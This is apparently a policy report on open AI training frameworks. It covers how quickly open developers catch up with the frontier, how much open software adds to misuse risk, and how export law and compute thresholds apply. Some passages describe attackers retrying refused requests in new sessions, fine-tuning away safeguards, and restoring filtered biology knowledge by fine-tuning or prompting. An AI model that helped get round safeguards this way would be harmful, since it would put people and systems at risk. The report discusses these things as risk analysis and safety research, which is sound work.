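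On Epoch AI's index, the larger version of GPT-OSS scores 140.8 and o3-mini, a closed OpenAI model, scores 141.6. OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025, 21 months before Snowball came out. If Snowball is as good as the larger GPT-OSS, it is at least 21 months behind. If it only matches the 20-billion-parameter version, the lag is probably longer. This is a rough check because Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-OSS runs from 135 to 148.

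### How GPT-3 spread

Cottier's study is an early attempt to measure how long other developers need to catch up with the leading labs, and to explain why. He compared nine language models, including GPT-3, and built a database of their compute, costs and team sizes. Companies rarely publish such figures, so most are his estimates, many with 90 percent confidence intervals. Under his strict definition of replication, a team had to train the same design from scratch and score within 2 percent of the original on the same tests.

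OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later but did not release it. Outsiders could not get the weights of a model as good as GPT-3 until 23 months after GPT-3's publication, when Meta offered OPT-175B to researchers who applied for access.

| | GPT-3 | OPT-175B |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the final run | $12 million ($5–33 million) | $1.7 million ($1.5–2.3 million) |
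| All compute, including trials | $49 million ($15–130 million) | $6 million ($4–10 million) |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |

Meta's final run cost about a seventh as much as OpenAI's. Better chips explain much of the saving, since Meta's A100s could be up to six times as efficient as the V100s OpenAI used. Cottier also says published research and open-source software made the job easier.

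He concluded that compute was the main obstacle, followed by expertise. In his model of an average project, compute cost 16 times as much as salaries and 31 times as much as collecting the raw text. A larger compute budget could partly make up for less skill. With about $10 million, a team could afford mistakes, and four people with two years of relevant experience between them might have replicated GPT-3. Only the top three to seven laboratories had the talent and hardware to do it with $2 million.

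The 23-month figure comes from a single successful replication of GPT-3, and some companies that could have replicated it sooner may not have wanted to. The wait has shortened since then. In December 2024, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 roughly matched it on a composite score from the research firm SemiAnalysis.

### Compute or "secret sauce"?

If compute was the main obstacle in 2022, a follower with good methods might still have found a way around it. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this with data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted the equation

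**ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(*C*) + period + developer + remainder**

Here *y* is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, after a correction for guessing. *C* is training compute, calculated with the rule from the first section. Ten times as much compute raises the left side by 0.79, enough to lift a score from 50 to 69 percent. The period term measures improvements shared by the whole field over time. The developer term, or "secret sauce", is whatever lets one company consistently get better scores than others from the same compute. The remainder is specific to each model.

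Each of these terms can be converted into an equivalent amount of compute. Microsoft's developer term is 1.407, so its models score as if it had used 10^(1.407/0.789), or about 61, times as much compute as a small developer. For DeepSeek, the multiple is only 2.3. Shared progress over the whole period had the same effect as using 7.5 times as much compute. Among models from the same company, those at the 90th percentile of efficiency are 41 times as efficient as those at the 10th.

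At the frontier, these advantages were small compared with the growth in compute. The best model in the earliest period, Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2 percent, and the best in the latest, GPT-4.5, scored 84.6 percent. Compute accounts for 77 percent of the first model's performance and 88 percent of the second's. At lower levels of performance, methods mattered much more. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15 percent fell 50-fold. A follower can therefore match older models with relatively little compute but needs far more to match the newest.

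The frontier result rests on two models, and the compute for GPT-4.5 is an outsider's guess. At 10^27.6 FLOP, it is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a later model. Using Grok 4's figure instead would lower compute's contribution to the rise in the equation's left side from 2.9 to about 2.2, still most of the total rise of 2.5. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the guessed figures, DeepSeek V3 became the best late model and compute contributed 1.5. The parts in the table for that analysis do not add up to its stated total, but the two models' scores imply a rise of 1.8, so compute again accounts for most of it.

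Results were broadly similar on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, where compute's share was 75 percent for the early model and 73 percent for the late one. But both benchmarks resemble school or university exams, and neither measures how well a model works as an agent. The data also end just as reasoning models were spreading. The researchers excluded the ten reasoning models they had because they could not count the compute those models use while answering. Including them lowered the estimate of how much frontier progress depends on scale.

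The developer estimates are weaker. Those for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek are so imprecise that these companies may have no advantage over small developers. The clearest advantages belong to companies such as Microsoft and Nvidia, which released many small models, and some of their apparent efficiency comes from distilling larger models. Mertens and colleagues deliberately count these "teacher models" as secret sauce, but their formula leaves out the compute used to train them.

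One of their own examples shows how much this can matter. The smallest major-developer model to reach 15 percent was Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at 10^21.4 FLOP, which is only enough to train a 4-billion-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a larger model and training what remained to imitate the original, so most of the computation behind it had already gone into the larger model. A newcomer without that larger model could not have trained Minitron with so little compute.

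### Will the gap close?

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) predicts that leading developers will lose most of their advantage. It compares a leader whose spending grows 3.57-fold each year with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000. Both benefit from better chips, which multiply the computation per dollar by 1.4 each year, and from better methods, which add a further factor of 2.8.

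The convergence comes from diminishing returns. In the formula they use, loss falls with effective compute *C* as

loss = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

and no amount of compute can bring it below 1.7. With a starting budget that buys 10²⁰ FLOP, the formula gives these differences:

| Years | Leader's yearly budget | Meek developer's budget | Difference in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 0 |
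| 3 | $45,000 | $1,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $336 million | $1,000 | 0.09 |
| 20 | $113 trillion | $1,000 | 0.01 |

The gap peaks after about 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the difference in budgets keeps growing. The last row is impossible, since the leader would be spending roughly the whole world's annual output. But a leader that stopped raising its budget earlier would have a slightly smaller advantage, so this does not undermine the argument. The timing is much less certain, since an older estimate of how loss falls with compute puts the peak at about ten years.

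Evidence from real models only partly supports the theory. Gundlach and colleagues found that among models sold at a fixed low price, scores had moved closer to the best available. They had to use parameter counts as a stand-in for training budgets, and by that measure the gap seemed constant or growing. They call these data inconclusive. They also doubt that their argument applies to reinforcement learning, which can teach a model things not found in human text, or to contests in which a slight edge decides who wins.

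*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) proves that whether a developer with less compute can catch up with the leader depends on how performance is measured. If the score has a maximum, such as 100 percent, a developer whose effective compute keeps growing eventually gets arbitrarily close to the leader. If the score has no maximum, the gap closes only when the score rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, and few useful measures rise that slowly.

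Their example of task length shows how the gap between two models can shrink by one measure and grow by another. Suppose a task consists of independent steps and a single mistake ruins it. With an error rate of *ε* per step, a model has an even chance of finishing a task of about 0.69/*ε* steps. That is 69 steps at a 1 percent error rate and 693 at 0.1 percent. If both models' error rates fall tenfold, the difference in accuracy per step shrinks from 0.9 to 0.09 percentage points, but the difference in task length grows from 624 steps to about 6,240. The better model's advantage will therefore be much easier to notice for a user who hands over a month's work than for one who checks every step.

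Chess programs are an example of convergence. A program running on a cheap phone can now beat the world champion, so a stronger program adds nothing for someone who only wants to beat people, though it still wins against the weaker one.

Fogelson and colleagues add that a gap can widen, possibly for a long time, before it eventually closes. Secret methods would delay convergence by slowing the follower's progress, as would methods that help large models more than small ones. Neither would prevent convergence on a measure with a maximum, as long as some progress still reaches everyone.

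The theory fits a university with a fixed budget better than it fits Moonshot or DeepSeek, which can also increase their spending. Mozilla's figures on task length, a measure with no maximum, show open-weight models catching up, with the length doubling every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. The data cover too short a period to support a forecast that these trends will continue and open-weight models will soon overtake closed ones, but they do show that open-weight companies are not "meek" in Gundlach's sense.

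### How much do frameworks contribute?

Cottier ranked open-source training tools third among the factors that sped up the replication of GPT-3, behind both publicity about GPT-3's capabilities and donated compute. He also described a "diffusion cascade", in which published tools, datasets and smaller models gradually give outsiders what they need to reproduce a closed model. In such a cascade, nobody can say exactly how much each input contributed.

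Marin's results give a rough idea of what better software can save. Hall reports that a 129-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model needed 6.7 times less computation than Marin's earlier dense recipe to reach the same quality, but training was only 3.6 times more efficient in practice on the older TPUs Marin was using. Perfect software and better-suited chips could therefore have recovered at most another factor of 1.9, which is similar to the difference in utilisation between Marin's largest run and Ai2's Olmo 3. By comparison, at the rate of progress that Gundlach and colleagues assume, better methods alone double efficiency about every eight months, and Grok 4 used about 200 times as much compute as Marin's largest model.

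Having a framework at all is worth more than a factor of two to a small team, which might otherwise spend its whole budget writing software. But a shared framework can't explain why some of its users get further than others. Fully open projects can download the same software that some Chinese companies use for leading open-weight models, so if software were most of what a project needed to catch up, Snowball would not be so far behind. The gap is more likely due to differences in compute, reinforcement-learning tasks and experienced staff.

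Published methods and better data have helped. Feuer reports that Snowball, before post-training, used a tenth of the compute of Marin's older 32-billion-parameter model and beat it on the tests Marin had used at that model's launch. The two models differ in design, optimizer and data, so the comparison does not show how much each change contributed. Cheaper chips add less per year in Gundlach's model, but every developer who can buy them benefits without doing new research.

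Starting from open weights saves a team the most work because it can skip pretraining. Distillation, which Hugging Face used for Open R1 and the Swiss team for Apertus, can then add skills that the starting model lacks. Student models usually learn best what their training examples cover, so good results on mathematics may not carry over to other work.

Distillation also cannot remove the lag entirely, because the teacher model has to exist first, and outsiders cannot train on its answers if the laboratory keeps it private. Nobody outside the companies knows how much the leading open-weight developers have learned from closed models, and the regression on 809 models cannot separate the effect of that learning from real efficiency.

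In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert suggests that closed laboratories could also pull ahead by applying reinforcement learning directly to feedback from their users. An open project can download the software for this kind of training, but it would need a popular product to collect the feedback.

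## Does open training software make dangerous AI easier to build?

So far, open training software has probably added little to the danger from AI. Someone who wants to misuse a language model can download one far better than any they could afford to train. That could change if developers stopped releasing strong models or learned to remove dangerous abilities before release, because attackers would then have to do some training themselves.

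### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what already exists. The test has six steps, and it works for training software too:

1. Name the threat and the people behind it.
2. Describe the risk that exists without the new technology.
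3. Describe the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that the technology adds risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven misuse studies and found that six left at least one step of the analysis incomplete. Those six may still have been right, but on their own they could not show that open models had made anything worse. In their own analysis, Kapoor and colleagues found that the marginal risk was low for automated searches for software flaws and considerable for fake sexual images of real people. The group included staff of EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Meta, which all release open models.

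The answers also go out of date. In February 2024 the group knew of no evidence that attackers had successfully used open models to find software flaws automatically, but such evidence existed by November 2026.

### What attackers use

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, reports that attackers are using "agentic offensive frameworks", which people originally wrote to test their own side's defences. These frameworks give a finished model tools and instructions but don't train it. The NCSC says attackers combine them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to models that run as a service.

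*UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC found nothing new in the attacks. The agents exploit known weaknesses with tools that a typical attacker could already get, but they work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. They are easy to detect, at least for now, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency saw.

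Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference that attackers use older open models such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome. If the model refuses a request, they can start a new session and try again. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker simply named the target and asked the model to find a way in. After 90 minutes, it had found and exploited a flaw in how the organisation's software handled database commands.

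This fits the NCSC's May 2025 forecast, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*. It predicted that most groups would use or adapt existing commercial and open models, and that only highly capable states would have the money, data and expertise to get the most out of AI in advanced operations.

There seems to be no public case of anyone pretraining a language model from scratch to do harm. That is only weak evidence that nobody has done it, because a government would keep such a project secret and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

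### Pretraining from scratch

A criminal group could repeat Puro-2B's training on rented GPUs for about $19,000, but the result would be much weaker than the models attackers already download. A model like Marin's largest would require $5 million to $8 million of GPU time, plus experienced staff and post-training. Meanwhile, Lawfare cites an independent evaluation in which Kimi 2.5, a free Chinese model, was competitive with the leading closed models of its time on structured cybersecurity tasks, though worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

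A free framework therefore gives criminals almost nothing they would want. It could save a government some work, but a government that can afford the chips can usually also pay engineers to write the software. The main attraction of pretraining would be full control over the data, including the ability to use material that other developers leave out.

### Fine-tuning an existing model

Free software matters more for fine-tuning, which costs far less than training a model from scratch. Attackers can fine-tune a model to remove its safeguards, and most protections fail within a few hundred training steps. But many free programs can fine-tune models, and a competent programmer could write another with PyTorch. Loui's account suggests that many attackers don't need to fine-tune.

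The clearest documented harm comes from image models. People have fine-tuned open models to produce sexual images of specific people, and once somebody shares such a model, others can use it without expertise. Kapoor and colleagues thought it was generally infeasible to stop the underlying models from spreading, some of which run on a phone, but feasible to crack down on the versions fine-tuned for this purpose.

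Reinforcement learning could add more danger than removing safeguards, because it can teach a model new skills. Developers use it to train models in mathematics and coding, and it also suits hacking because a program can check whether an attack on a test machine succeeded. The open frameworks for training agents would save an attacker a lot of work, but the attacker would still need many practice tasks and much more compute than for simple fine-tuning. None of the NCSC or CrowdStrike accounts describes anyone training a model to hack this way, but this is probably where open training software adds the most risk.

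### Specialised biological models

Some potentially dangerous models need very little compute to train. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes and took about 10²⁰ FLOP to train. At the speed in the 7-billion-parameter example, training it would take about 70 GPU-hours and cost about $210. This estimate is rough because AlphaFold is not a language model and would run at a different speed.

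Pilz and colleagues warn that tools similar to those that predict a protein's shape could help with parts of making a weapon, though predicting a shape is far from enough to make one. A training run this small fits on one server, so it doesn't need software that splits a model among hundreds of GPUs. Large-scale frameworks therefore add almost no risk here, and the high price of chips offers no protection either.

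General chatbots raise a different concern because they could explain biology to a novice. Kapoor and colleagues cite two studies from early 2024 in which language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed to make biological weapons, compared with the internet. Models have improved greatly since. In 2025 Anthropic strengthened its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic scientific training to make such weapons. Kapoor's and Pilz's groups both point to defences at later stages, and Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening DNA orders.

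### How much time do defenders have?

Each year, a dollar buys more compute, and a given amount of compute yields better performance. Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of these improvements. The **access effect** is that a given level of performance becomes cheaper, so more people can reach it. The **performance effect** is that the same budget buys a better model, so the biggest spenders usually reach new abilities first.

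Suppose an ability costs $100 million to reach today, and better chips and methods together multiply what a dollar buys by 3.9 each year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues assumed:

| Years from now | Cost of reaching today's ability | What $100 million buys, compared with today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 1 |
| 1 | $26 million | 3.9 times as much |
| 3 | $1.7 million | 59 times as much |
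| 5 | $111,000 | 902 times as much |

Real costs have sometimes fallen faster. Mertens and colleagues found that the cost of reaching low scores on MMLU-Pro fell 50-fold in about two years, or almost 8,000-fold when small developers are included. These figures leave out the cost of any larger models that the cheap ones learned from.

Pilz and colleagues call the delay between the two effects a "critical period", during which the leading developers can find a dangerous ability, warn governments and use their better models to build defences before others catch up. In the example, a group with $1.7 million would have to wait three years.

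Once a model's weights are published, people can download it without waiting until they can train one themselves. The best open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones, so defenders have months to prepare for people who can download a model, but years to prepare for those who have to train one. Restricting training software would not give defenders more time to prepare for the first group.

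Events in 2026 suggest how short it can be. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) recalls that in June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. By late September, software makers had issued patches at record rates, but observers had not yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) now dates the rise it has seen to September. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, also warned that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can.

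Extra time helps less when attack is inherently easier than defence. Defenders can use a better model to find a software flaw before attackers exploit it with a weaker one, but Pilz and colleagues doubt that even a very good protein model would make it easy to find a cure for a biological agent designed with a weaker model's help.

### Can developers leave dangerous knowledge out?

*Deep Ignorance*, a paper from EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, describes an attempt to make open weights safer by removing dangerous biology from the pretraining data. The first filter searched each document for words on a blocklist, and documents with at least two went to a small classifier trained on 198,184 examples. More than 90 percent of documents passed the first filter without needing the classifier, so the process added less than 1 percent to the training compute. The strictest version skipped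 the classifier and dropped every document the blocklist had caught, which was 8.4 percent of the main pretraining set.

The researchers trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 550 billion tokens. They tested the models with questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest of the four answers would have scored 46 percent on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. The researchers found no loss of unrelated abilities.

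They then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. They compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's internal processing of a dangerous subject.

| Attack | Filtered data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on relevant biology | Largely resisted | Failed much sooner |
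| Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text | Resisted | Failed quickly |
| Putting a relevant passage in the prompt | Failed | Resisted |
| Fine-tuning and a passage in the prompt | Failed | Failed |

Models that combined the two defences also failed against the last attack. An agent that can search the web could therefore make up for much of what a filtered model doesn't know, although its user could also search without the model. The researchers also tried adding false biology documents to the training data, but this did not improve on filtering.

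The fine-tuning attack took 17 hours on two H200s, which would cost about $136 at $4 per GPU-hour. Retraining the model on unfiltered data would take about 16,000 H100-hours, or $47,000, so an attacker could spend a hundred times as much on fine-tuning and still pay less than the cost of retraining. The experiment does not show whether filtering would remain effective against that much fine-tuning. The models were also small, and the questions tested factual knowledge, which is only part of what someone would need to cause harm.

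If filtering gets better, training software will matter more to attackers, because they will need it to restore what developers have removed.

### Safety research that needs open training

*Deep Ignorance* is an example of safety research that could not have been done with only finished weights or paid access to a closed model. It notes that several leading companies have mentioned filtering their pretraining data, but none has given precise details of what it removed or how well the filtering worked.

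Ai2 lists other problems that independent researchers have studied with its open releases, including unintended behaviour, gaps in medical knowledge, the origins of reasoning and the reuse of human-written text. Some of this work requires more than a model's weights. Researchers have to search the training data to find out whether a model is repeating a book, and they need checkpoints from during training to see when an ability appeared. Kapoor and colleagues likewise argue that only someone with the training data can tell whether a model has amplified a bias or merely copied it.

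### Caution and openness

The best argument for caution is that nobody can recall software after its release, and training gets cheaper every year. If companies stopped publishing the weights of strong models, attackers would still have the frameworks, the recipes and unfiltered data. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their test does not cover unforeseen risks. Pilz and colleagues add that some future models may be inherently hard to control. Even if the leading laboratories refused to deploy such a model, falling costs would eventually let someone less careful build it.

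Frameworks account for only a small part of the fall in training costs, and chips and methods would keep improving without them. A group that could pay for a dangerous pretraining run could also pay for the software, so a lack of free frameworks would mainly stop students and small laboratories. This argument is weaker for reinforcement learning on downloaded models, where an attacker needs much less money and the software is a larger share of the work.

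The best argument for openness is that outsiders can test safety methods instead of relying on the companies that sell the models. Pilz and colleagues would give the weights of advanced models only to responsible researchers. That access would be enough for many studies, but not for *Deep Ignorance*, which required control over pretraining. However, *Deep Ignorance* used models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, and Ai2's new research suite stops at 2.7 billion. These projects are good reasons to publish training software and small models, but much weaker reasons to release the weights of a frontier model.

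## Could governments control AI through training software?

Governments have little chance of controlling AI through training frameworks that anyone can already download. They have more power over chips, the data centres that rent them out, and the few companies that train the largest models. Software still affects these controls, because better software lets a developer do more with the chips it can get.

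### Chips and code compared

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why chips suit regulation: governments can detect large clusters, exclude people from using them, measure their power and trace them to a few suppliers. It also rates "algorithms", a category that includes the source code for training.

| Property | Chips | Algorithms |
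|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low |
| Excludable | High | Low |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium |
| Few suppliers | High | Medium |

Training frameworks are harder to detect than the clusters they run on, because a framework is just text that fits on any laptop. A cluster with tens of thousands of chips needs a large building, cooling and permits, and can draw as much power as tens of thousands of American homes. Even if inspectors found the data centre, they would not know from the outside what software it was running.

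The owner of a chip can disconnect an unwanted user, and a chip busy with one person's work is unavailable to others. Neither limit applies to published code, a difference sometimes called the "copy problem". For example, the Apertus team would still have its copies of Megatron-LM and verl if Nvidia and ByteDance took the originals offline.

Governments can measure software in some ways, but the measurements are a poor guide to risk. OLMo-core trains Ai2's tutorial model on two GPUs and was also used to train Olmo 3 on 1,024, so a rule for everyone who uses it would treat a student and a large laboratory alike. Governments can distinguish between them with a rule based on the number of chips.

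Training software is also less concentrated than it looks. Most open frameworks depend on PyTorch, but its maintainers cannot take back versions they have already released, even if they refuse to write new ones. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most advanced AI chips, has more control because it can refuse an order, and its customers can't easily go elsewhere.

### Where some leverage remains

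A government could order GitHub or Hugging Face to remove a framework. New users would find it harder to get, and fixes would reach existing users more slowly. But many people would still have copies, and someone in another country could post one the same day. Users might then struggle to tell an unaltered copy from one that someone had tampered with.

Pressuring maintainers would work more slowly and might do more damage, because a neglected framework stops working well with new chips and libraries, as happened with GPT-NeoX. However, companies that depend on a framework would have good reason to take over its maintenance. Tech Policy Press also points out that contributors to open frameworks often live on several continents. An American order would not reach ByteDance or Z.ai, which develop two of the main reinforcement learning frameworks.

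Unpublished code is easier to protect. A government can require laboratories to guard their private frameworks against theft, and it can also restrict whom they share them with. Sastry and colleagues expected leading developers to become more secretive about their methods anyway. But engineers who change employers take much of what they know with them.

Companies that run training as a service, such as Baseten, can check who their customers are and turn some away, since the customer never needs a copy of the software. But those customers can rent chips directly and install a free framework, so the checks would have to cover chip rental too.

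Developers could also build reporting into a framework, so that it notified a registry whenever someone started a run on more than, say, 1,000 GPUs. Anyone with the source code could delete the reporting code. The reports might give a government a useful count of ordinary large runs, but they would miss anyone determined to hide a run. Even closed software gives its maker only partial control, as the Puro-2B team's modified Nvidia driver showed.

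### Published software in US export law

American export controls cover software as well as goods, but they exclude most software that is already public. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, as of August 2026, unclassified software is outside the controls once its developer has made it available "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", which can be done by posting it on a public website. A framework that anyone can download and share therefore needs no export licence.

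The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and Open Source Software* applies this reading to open-source projects in general. (The EAR, or Export Administration Regulations, are the main American rules on exporting items with both civilian and military uses.) The foundation says that ending the exclusion would be a major policy shift and that EU rules similarly exclude software in the public domain.

There are two exceptions. Some encryption software remains controlled unless it meets further conditions. Files that a 3D printer or computer-controlled machine tool can use directly to make a firearm or its frame also remain controlled, even if somebody has posted them online. American law can therefore restrict a file that is already public. But a similar exception for AI would fit a ready-made package for training a model to attack computer networks better than it would fit PyTorch, which is a general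 tool and lacks the single obvious use of a firearm file.

A private product is not exempt from the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) just because it contains open-source code. For encryption, officials assess the new product as a whole, according to *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Department of Commerce that runs export controls.

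### The encryption precedent

The American government has tried to restrict published software before. It failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s, and in the 1990s it classed strong encryption as a munition. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that knowledge of encryption spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, while industry lobbied against the rules. The government had largely lifted the rules by 2000.

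Some of the pressure came from the courts. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, sued because he needed a licence to publish his encryption program online. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that a district court ruled for him in August 1997, finding the licensing regulations an unconstitutional "prior restraint", a restriction that blocks speech or publication before it happens. An appeals panel agreed in May 1999. Judge Fletcher wrote for the panel that the regulations burdened scientific expression, gave officials "boundless discretion" and lacked adequate procedural safeguards.

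The panel's opinion in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* is not a binding precedent, however, because the appeals court withdrew it in September 1999, when Chief Judge Hug (1999) ordered that a larger group of judges rehear the case. In April 2000, a different appeals court ruled in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger that the First Amendment protects source code. That protection allows some regulation, but a law requiring a licence to publish a training framework would probably face the same challenge.

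Model weights are less clearly speech than source code is, because they are numbers produced by a training run rather than text that people write and read. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats the question as unsettled, and recommends that any licensing system include First Amendment protections regardless.

Officials eventually accepted that controlling public encryption software achieved little. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Publicly Available Mass Market Encryption Software* (2011) removed public copies of widely sold encryption programs from the regulations. According to the notice, as quoted by the compliance company Visual Compliance, deregulating such software would not affect export policy because anyone could download it. Developers who publish encryption source code now only have to email the government.

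Encryption software is only partly comparable to AI training frameworks. An encryption program needs only an ordinary computer, so once people had the code, governments had nothing else to control. Training a frontier model requires thousands of scarce chips as well as a framework.

### Controls on models

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which placed model weights under export control for the first time, covering models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that models with published weights were exempt. The rule also limited chip exports, sorting countries into three tiers. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not formally withdraw it until 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms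 that the withdrawal also removed the export control category for model weights.

The government had meanwhile used export controls to restrict access to running models. Its June 2026 order to Anthropic was the first such use, according to legal commentators cited by Woodward and Rogoyski. Anthropic restored access to the more widely used of the two models on 1 July. It could comply with the order only because it held the weights. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) notes that developers lose this control once they publish weights, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

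Tech Policy Press reports that the administration has suggested going further by restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged copying of American ones through distillation. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called sanctions "on the table", and that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions on open models. These proposals concern finished models and the companies that host them. A ban on hosting Chinese weights would not stop anyone from using verl, although sanctions on a company that maintains a framework could make American firms nervous about contributing to it.

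### Compute thresholds

Laws on AI models often use training compute to determine which developers have duties. Regulators can estimate this compute before a model is finished, and it is a rough guide to a general-purpose model's abilities.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute, and it can change the threshold without a new law. The Commission's 2025 guidelines use a lower figure, 10²³ FLOP, as a sign that a text-generating model is general-purpose.

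The Act partly exempts open-source models. A developer that releases a model under a free and open licence, and publishes its weights and information about its design and use, does not have to prepare the technical documentation that the Act otherwise requires for regulators and for companies building on the model. The developer must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. The exemption does not apply to models that pose systemic risk. The Act also exempts people who publish free software tools from a duty to help the makers of high-risk systems comply, so a framework's developers take on few obligations because of what others build with it.

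California's SB 53, passed in 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Their developers must publish information about each new model and report serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law has no exemption for open models.

The table applies these thresholds to a run of 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the size of Marin's 535-billion-parameter run.

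| Rule | Threshold in FLOP | Size of the run | Duties for an open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | 10²³ | 25 times the threshold | Copyright policy and data summary |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | A quarter of the threshold | None, unless the Commission designates the model |
| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | One fortieth | None |
| AI Diffusion Rule, withdrawn | 10²⁶ | One fortieth | None |

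The EU duties apply only if the developer places the model on the European market, and it may be arguable whether a non-profit that gives its model away does so. The EU count includes post-training, but Marin would have to use three times as much compute for post-training as it used for pretraining to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. Apertus is closer to the limit. Its larger model used about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a successor trained with 50% more compute would lose the open-source exemption. The 7-billion-parameter example in the first section, at 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, falls just below even the lowest threshold.

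A fixed compute threshold covers less of the danger as training methods become more efficient. If efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues assume, then about 16 months from now a training run the size of Marin's could produce a model as good as one that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today. A regulator could lower the threshold, but each reduction would subject more universities and small companies to the rules. Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from such rules, partly to protect privacy.

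### Chips and cloud customers

The United States has relied mainly on chip controls. For years it has required licences to sell advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent the chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the November rule that also withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, tries to close this gap. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will supply a significant amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres and chip sellers must investigate who owns their customers.

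Morrison Foerster gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". For each chip, this is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. A GB200, the type of GPU Marin used, performs about 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it counts as

2,500 × 16 = 40,000 units.

The limit is therefore about 300 of these GPUs, and Marin's run used 704. A Chinese company that stayed just under the limit could still repeat Marin's pretraining in about six months at the speed per GPU that Marin achieved. With software that reached 43 percent utilisation instead of 20, as Ai2 did on older chips, it would need about three months. One such allocation would be far too small for a run like Grok 4's, but the company could still train a respectable open model, and better software would let it do more training with the same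 GPUs.

Checks on cloud customers could also help governments find large training runs at home. A 2023 executive order required developers to report very large runs and clusters, and called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Sastry and colleagues warn that such reporting can expose personal data and trade secrets, and that control over computing can give a government too much power.

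### Review before release

A developer can also publish in stages, giving a new model first to testers, then to trusted researchers, and to everyone only if nobody finds a serious danger. Woodward and Rogoyski note that a June 2026 executive order created a standing government process for reviewing frontier models before release. Such a review has to happen before the first public release, and it makes more sense for weights than for frameworks. Testers can ask a model for help with an attack, but they would learn little from testing a framework, because its results depend on the data and chips that other people supply.

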